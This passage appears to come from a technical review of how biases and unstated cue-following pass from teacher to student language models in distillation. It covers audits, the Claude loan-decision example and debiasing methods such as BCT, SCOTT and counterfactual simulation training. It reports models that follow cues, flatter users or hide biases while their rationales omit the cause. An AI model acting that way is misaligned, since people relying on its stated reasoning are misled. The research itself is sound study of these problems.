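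Several studies have found more bias in distilled models than in the comparison models. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy et al., 2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary instruct models. One measure was how often a response endorsed a stereotype, first with neutral instructions and then with instructions that encouraged bias without naming a group.

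| Models | Neutral instructions | Instructions encouraging bias |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct models | 4.91% | 1.82% |
| SFT on reasoning traces | 4.46% | 6.85% |
| Distilled from a reasoning teacher | 10.50% | 8.75% |
| Reinforcement learning | 14.40% | 11.15% |

Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation can pass on or amplify a teacher's biased associations. The rates alone can't show this, because the models trained by reinforcement learning had even higher rates, which might suggest that reasoning training in general is the cause. But one of those models, DeepScaleR, started from a distilled DeepSeek model, so that group is not free of a teacher's influence either.

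Another problem is that the study compares the smallest distilled model with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, although DeepSeek built that student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model without the instruct model's tuning. Some of the difference between the two may therefore exist because the student never had the instruct model's caution, rather than because it acquired bias.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) includes a control that most audits lack. The researchers studied text and image classifiers, whose students learn to match the teacher's output scores and write no rationales. The training data contained misleading patterns, such as a background that usually appears with a certain kind of bird. They measured bias as the gap between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on harder data where the pattern fails.

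The distilled students were generally more biased than their teachers, especially the smallest students. Using a larger teacher didn't reliably reduce the bias. In one case, with ordinary training, switching the smallest student to a larger teacher raised the gap from 6.5 to 8.1.

Cheng and colleagues also trained students of the same size without a teacher. These students had almost the same accuracy as the distilled ones on the harder data but did worse on the ordinary data, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. In a made-up example, a student trained alone might score 80% on the ordinary data and 60% on the harder data, and a distilled student 84% and 60%. The distilled student's larger gap, 24 points instead of 20, makes distillation look harmful, although that student makes no more mistakes on the harder data. Most of the difference between student and teacher on the harder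 data probably comes from the student's size.

The comparisons in these studies leave different explanations open:

| Comparison | Other explanations for a difference, besides the teacher's bias |
|---|---|
| Student before and after distillation | New prompt format, amplified habits, effects of any fine-tuning |
| Student and teacher | Size, pretraining, different abilities |
| Distilled model and a similar instruct model | Different starting weights, lost or missing safety training |
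| Students with and without a teacher | Better general accuracy, effects of imitating any teacher |
| Students of a biased and an unbiased teacher | Other differences between the two teachers |

A second student is still needed even when we know which heads carry the bias. A student that inherited a stronger response to cues would probably use the same heads as one that developed it alone, since the heads are already there. The Llama 3.1 base model would be a good choice for testing this. Two teachers with different cue-following rates could write rationales for the same Tulu prompts, and an experimenter could train a copy of the base model on each set and test both copies in chat format and in plain text. If the copies differed in only one format, that would suggest that the teachers had taught the format unequally well. The teachers would be the more likely cause of a difference that appeared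 in both formats.

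## Trials of remedies

Testing a remedy for a bias also tests how the bias passes from teacher to student. If a developer changes one part of the training data and the bias disappears, that part probably transmitted it.

A remedy can reduce an unstated bias by changing the answers or by changing the rationales. In the earlier example, a user's remark switched 20 of a model's 80 correct answers from right to wrong, and 11 of the 20 rationales didn't mention the remark. One remedy might cut the switched answers to 8, with 4 rationales that don't mention the remark. Another might leave all 20 answers switched but cut the number of rationales that don't mention it to 4. Both leave an unstated bias of 4 in 80, but the second still leaves 20 wrong answers, compared with 8 for the first.

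Few trials have used a separate teacher and student. In most of them, a model learned from its own corrected output.

### Screening the teacher

A developer who knows a teacher's biases can choose another teacher or correct its data. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases that a model's rationales leave out. For a loan-approval task, one language model reads 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision, such as religion or a formal tone. Another writes two versions of each application, one with a proposed attribute and one without, and the model under test decides on both.

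Only pairs with different decisions count as evidence. If the attribute has no effect, the number of applications that succeed only with it ($b$) should be about equal to the number that succeed only without it ($c$). McNemar's test compares the two using $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, which is large when the imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. The search then discards any attribute that appears as a reason in the rationales for more than 30% of these pairs.

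One pair of loan applications described a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the version that described the janitor as Caucasian, calling the income inconsistent with the job and flagging possible fraud, but approved the version that described the janitor as African American, calling the income strong. Over 1,490 pairs, Claude approved the minority version 6.0 percentage points more often, and it gave ethnicity as a reason in only 1.7% of the responses where the decision changed.

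To measure the search's error rate, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B instructions that biased its decisions and told it either to hide the bias or to state it. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly discarded all 40 stated ones. It missed six because the model that checks rationales for mentions of a bias wrongly counted related financial terms. That model agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 rationales.

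The miss rate for natural biases is probably higher than 15%. The biases found in unmodified models changed approval rates by only 1.5 to 6 points, and at typical sample sizes the search has an 80% chance of finding an effect of 4 to 5 points. The search also can't find a bias that nobody proposes. Option order, for example, isn't an attribute of a loan application, so a developer would have to add it to the list by hand.

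The search needs only the model's responses, so it works on commercial teachers. A developer who plans to distil the teacher should also keep the discarded attributes that changed decisions, because a student can learn stated preferences too. Arcuschin and colleagues found no unstated bias in Grok 4.1 Fast on university admissions, largely because its rationales mentioned most demographic factors, but they note that the underlying biases still exist.

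Activation probes need more access to the model. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using only rationales that didn't mention the hint. Before a model had written anything, the probes predicted whether it would switch to the hinted answer, with an AUC of 65% to 82%. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random case where the model switched higher than a random case where it didn't, so guessing would give 50%.

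For a given AUC, the number of errors depends on where the developer sets the cut-off. Suppose the AUC is 80% and the scores of switched and unswitched answers follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that catches 80% of the switched answers would then also flag about 36% of the unswitched ones. From 1,000 records with 100 switched answers, the developer would remove 80 switched records and about 327 good ones.

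When a model's answer matches the hint, a correctness filter does not show whether the model would have given that answer without the hint. Probes applied at the end of the rationale estimate this, and they outperformed GPT-5 nano, which read the whole rationale.

The probes require labelled examples with and without hints, as well as the teacher's activations, which rules out most commercial teachers. Someone who can remove the hint could instead rerun the teacher without it and compare the answers, so the probe mainly saves computation. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not use their probes to correct a model or clean a student's training data, and Arcuschin and colleagues did not train any students either. An experimenter can use either method to decide which bias to look for in a student, but not to predict whether the student will have it.

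### Rationales written without the cue

Deleting suspicious records had little effect in the studies of Gemini and OLMo, which makes replacing them more attractive. If the hidden influence is the correct answer, the developer can hide it from the teacher or ask the teacher to derive the answer first. For cues in the prompt, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called BCT.

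The model first answers a question without a cue. The developer then adds a cue that points to a random option, and fine-tunes the model to give its original response to the new prompt. With the earlier question about pens, it works like this:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt without a cue | Pens cost £2 for three. How much do twelve pens cost? (A) £6 (B) £8 (C) £12 (D) £24 |
| The model's response | Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs £2, so the four groups cost £8. The answer is (B). |
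| Training prompt | The same question, followed by "I think it's (D), but I'm curious what you get." |
| Training completion | The same response, ending in (B) |

The loss for one record is

$$L(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x,c),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question, $c$ the cue and $\theta_0$ the weights before training. A model that fitted these records perfectly would respond as if the cue were absent, so the shift $\delta$ from the exponential tilt would be zero. The method doesn't need to know the right answers. If the model had worked out £6, it would learn to keep answering £6 whatever the user suggested.

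Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such records, half with rationales and half with answers alone, plus 10,000 general instructions. The only cue in training was a user's suggestion, worded in many ways. They also trained a control model on its own responses to prompts without cues. The table shows how much more often, on question sets not used in training, each model chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of two answers, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

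| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Black squares beside the right answers in worked examples | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Wrong answer attributed to the model | 33% | 32% | 25% |
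| Worked examples of bets whose outcomes match the odds | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two answers | 51% | 48% | 49% |

BCT reduced the trained cue's effect by 86% and the other eight cues' effects by an average of 37%. The control reduced them by 28% and 12%, so some of the improvement came from fine-tuning of any kind. The variety of wordings also mattered, since using a single wording of the user's suggestion reduced the other eight cues' effects by only 20%.

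Most of the benefit evidently came from training on the final answers. A model trained on answers alone still showed 30% less bias when it wrote rationales, measured on cues not used in training. Training on the wording of the argument added some further benefit.

BCT reduced the model's bias but did not make the remaining bias easier to see. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 answers that had followed a cue and found that, for most cues, none of the rationales mentioned the cue. When the cue was the user's suggestion, 4% of the rationales mentioned it before training and none did afterwards.

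### Shuffling the options

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) barely changed the effect of answer order. As Chua and colleagues note, BCT needs a prompt without the bias, and none exists here because the answers must be listed in some order. The nearest substitute for such a prompt is to combine several orders.

*Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) describes how to train a separate student to correct for the teacher's sensitivity to the order of answer options. The teacher scores each question with its options in every possible order, and the student learns to predict the average from any one order. Suppose a question has two options, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 80% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The student's target is 65% in both cases. Four options have 24 orders, so each training question requires 24 teacher calls, but the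 trained student only has to run once per question. The basic method also requires the teacher's probabilities, which commercial models don't always provide.

Rationales can't be averaged in this way, but a developer could take a majority vote. Suppose a teacher with a bias towards the first option answers the question about pens in four orders:

| Order of the options | Teacher's answer | Letter in the student's record |
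|---|---|---|
| £6, £8, £12, £24 | £8 | B |
| £8, £12, £24, £6 | £8 | A |
| £12, £24, £6, £8 | £12 | D |
| £24, £6, £8, £12 | £8 | C |

The majority answer is £8. The developer takes one rationale for £8 and uses it in all four records, changing only the option letter. The student then sees each letter equally often and no longer sees the £12 answer, which came from the option's position. Voting across orders keeps more hard questions than a filter that requires the teacher to be right in every order. It doesn't help when the teacher is so uncertain that it picks whichever option comes first, because each option then gets one vote.

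This version extends the two methods, and neither study tested it. It would remove the link between position and answer but would not train a student to report when position had influenced its answer.

### What consistency training leaves in place

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared BCT with three related methods. BCT matches the model's text with and without the cue, while the other methods match its internal activations, its attention patterns or how often it gives the cued answer. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,213 questions with a suggested answer, and the models replied with a letter and no rationale.

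All four methods reduced the effect of the trained cue, even when it suggested the correct answer. Before training, on questions they got wrong without help, models followed correct and incorrect suggestions more than half the time. After training, both rates fell by about the same amount. This is reasonable for a cue that carries no information, but real users' suggestions are sometimes correct. Changing BCT's training targets to account for whether the cue was correct mostly weakened the whole effect. The repair for evidence bypass avoided this problem by pairing prompts whose evidence supports different answers.

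The improvement also depended on the cue's position, which in training was always before the question. For cues of similar initial strength, matching Llama's activations removed 82% of cue-following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. When the researchers varied the cue's position in BCT's training data, BCT also worked for cues at the end of the prompt, but its effect on Llama was halved for cues at the front.

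The debiased models still used the attention heads that carry cues to the answer. Resetting these heads, as in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining cue-driven errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The training had apparently weakened the cue's effect but left the mechanism in place. A short round of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions then increased cue-following again, as it also did in the original models. A debiased model that later becomes a student might therefore regain some of its bias from any teacher.

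### Learning from a more careful teacher

In all these trials of BCT, the model learned from its own responses. The method would be easy to adapt to distillation, because a teacher can answer the clean prompts and the developer can then add cues to those prompts before training the student. The simplest control student in the inheritance formula also learns this way. The records could be a small part of the training data. Chua and colleagues included 2,000 among 100,000 examples, and the effect of cues the model had not been trained on still fell by 34%.

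Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, came close to testing this. They trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash on prompts containing a user's wrong suggestion, paired with either the model's own clean responses or GPT-3.5's. Models trained on GPT-3.5's responses were less resistant to the suggestion and did worse on general knowledge, except that the smallest Gemma was equally resistant either way.

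The likely reason is that GPT-3.5 was older and weaker than the models it taught, which is the reverse of normal distillation. In a separate test on harmful requests, responses from the previous generation of Gemini or Gemma were sometimes better than the model's own and sometimes worse. So another model's responses can be good training data, but nobody has shown that a strong teacher's clean rationales make a small student resist cues.

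*Failing to Falsify* (2026) provides more direct evidence, but for a different bias, confirmation bias. It used a puzzle in which a model has to discover a rule by proposing tests. The teacher was instructed to think in opposites, and the student was trained to reproduce the teacher's tests from an ordinary prompt. When both started as the same Qwen3 model, the student solved about as many puzzles as the teacher did with the instruction. Learning from a larger teacher also raised the student's success rate and reduced its measured confirmation bias.

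The student never saw the instruction but picked up its effect from the teacher's text. A helpful hidden influence can therefore reach a student in much the same way as a harmful one. However, the careful habit is visible in the tests in this puzzle, and the effect of an unmentioned cue on a rationale may be much harder to copy.

Debiasing the teacher's weights may be less effective than changing the text it generates. Cheng and colleagues found that their distilled classifiers were usually more biased than the teachers. They suggest better augmented data, repeated rounds of distillation, or starting the student from the teacher's weights, though this last option requires the two models to have compatible designs.

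### Making the student follow its rationale

Other remedies change the training objective. An early example, *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), addressed rationales that had little to do with their answers. In a sample of 100 rationales from GPT-3, 37% did not justify the answer. *SCOTT* directly tested distillation from a 20-billion-parameter teacher, GPT-NeoX, to a 3-billion-parameter student, T5.

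The teacher saw the correct answer $a^*$ and wrote its rationale by contrastive decoding. At each step, it chose the token $t$ with the highest value of

$$\log P(t\mid q,a^*,t_{<i})+\log\frac{P(t\mid q,a^*,t_{<i})}{P(t\mid q,a',t_{<i})},$$

where $q$ is the question, $t_{<i}$ the rationale so far and $a'$ a wrong answer or an empty string. The second term favours tokens that become more likely when the teacher sees the right answer. Suppose one token has a probability of 30% with either answer, while another has 20% with the right answer and 5% with the wrong one. Ordinary decoding picks the first token. Contrastive decoding picks the other, because $0.20\times0.20/0.05=0.8$ is larger than $0.30\times0.30/0.30=0.3$.

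Human readers judged that 63% of the rationales supported their answers when contrastive decoding used a wrong answer as the contrast, compared with 48% under ordinary decoding. But the method pushes the teacher away from text it would have written without knowing the answer. Later experiments on maths showed that arguing towards a known answer can badly harm a student's performance, and contrastive decoding could make this harm worse. Wang and colleagues tested commonsense and factual questions, where the harm may be small.

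Their counterfactual training worked on the student. The teacher also wrote a rationale $r'$ for a wrong answer $a'$, and the student learned to give that answer when it received that rationale:

$$L_{\text{counterfactual}}=-\sum_i\log P(a'_i\mid q,r',a'_{<i}).$$

Some training records contain a false rationale, and a keyword distinguishes them from ordinary records. The loss on these records covers only the answer, so the student doesn't learn to write the false rationale. This training is meant to stop the student from going straight from the question to a familiar answer while ignoring what it has written. Afterwards, the students' rationales were better guides to their answers, and accuracy stayed about the same.

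Neither part of SCOTT targets cues. If a user's remark leads a student to write a one-sided case for option D and then choose D, the rationale and answer are consistent, but the student is no less biased and its rationale still doesn't mention the remark.

### Rationales that reveal the cue's effect

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to disclose a cue's influence on their answers. The model answers each question with and without the cue. Another language model, the observer, reads the cued prompt, the rationale and the answer, and predicts what the model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model has up to ten attempts to rewrite its rationale to state the cue's influence, so that the observer predicts correctly.

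Training then raises the probability of responses whose rationales led to correct predictions and lowers the probability of the others:

$$L=-R\log p_\theta(r^+,y^+\mid x)-\lambda R\log\left(1-p_\theta(r^-,y^-\mid x)+\varepsilon\right).$$

Here $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the good and bad rationales for prompt $x$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are their answers. The weight $R$ depends on whether the rationale helped or misled the observer, $\lambda$ is 0.4, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The training data also include many prompts without cues to keep the model's ordinary answers stable.

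Before training, the observer detected 12% of the cue-driven answers from GPT-OSS-120B on a logic dataset called SNLI. After training, it detected 87% and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the other answers, so it had not simply learned to attribute every answer to a cue.

In one example, a user described eating a donut that a spouse had been saving and suggested that this was morally acceptable. Before training, the model agreed and called the act minor. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable, but then wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view and gave the same answer as before. Hase and Potts explicitly allow this. The training makes a model more open about its bias but is not meant to make it less biased.

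The effect carried over to cues that were not in the training data, but hardly at all to cues against an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts scored Qwen3-235B by the geometric mean of its detection rate and its rate of correct clearances. This score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

The models rewrote their own rationales, so the study does not show whether a student would inherit their openness about cues. A teacher trained this way could still help a developer find answers that were determined by a cue. Suppose a cue determines 2,000 of a teacher's 10,000 answers. Detecting 12% of these would leave 1,760 in the data, while detecting 87% would leave 260 and wrongly flag at most 240 others. The developer could then replace the flagged records with responses to prompts without the cue. A student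 trained on the unfiltered records might learn both to follow the cue and to disclose that it does so.

### Calibrating the teacher as the student learns

Hu and colleagues designed their correction for a student that learns from a separate, biased teacher. Like the method of Yamamoto and Wainwright, it needs an outside check on the teacher, in this case a reward for complete answers on one set of questions. The student trains on another set with no rewards.

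Each round compares two next tokens at the same point in an answer, one from the teacher and one from the current student. The original pretrained model picks one of them in proportion to its probabilities and finishes the answer. A verifier gives the answer a reward $R$ between 0 and 1, and the method keeps the comparison with probability $e^{(R-1)/\lambda}$. The method then uses the kept comparisons to adjust a copy of the teacher and moves the student closer to that copy.

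Suppose the teacher's token leads to a right answer 80% of the time and the student's token 40% of the time, and the pretrained model finds both equally likely. If $\lambda$ is 1, the method keeps every right answer and 37% of the wrong ones. The teacher's token then appears in about 58% of the kept comparisons, and the copy learns to prefer it by that margin. If the teacher had chosen its token because of a cue, and that token led to worse answers than the student's, the copy would learn to prefer the student's token.

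Hu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the student approaches the best model in its class, but the guaranteed convergence is slow. Halving the error bound takes 16 times as many rounds, and later rounds use more samples, so going from 100 to 1,600 rounds raises the number of student answers from about 15,000 to 3.8 million. Actual training might converge faster.

The checked questions must also expose the bias. If none of them contains a misleading suggestion from a user, the rewards can't be used to learn how the teacher should have responded to one. When the correction transfers imperfectly to the student's questions, the bound gains an extra term of $2\lambda H\delta$, where $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens and $\delta$ is the largest remaining error in a token's log-probability. With $\lambda=1$, an error of 0.01 and rationales of up to 2,000 tokens, this term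 is 40, far larger than the reward's entire range, so the guarantee is of little use for long rationales unless the correction transfers almost perfectly. Because the reward depends on answer quality, the method could make a student less biased, but it doesn't encourage the student to mention a cue unless the verifier also rewards that.
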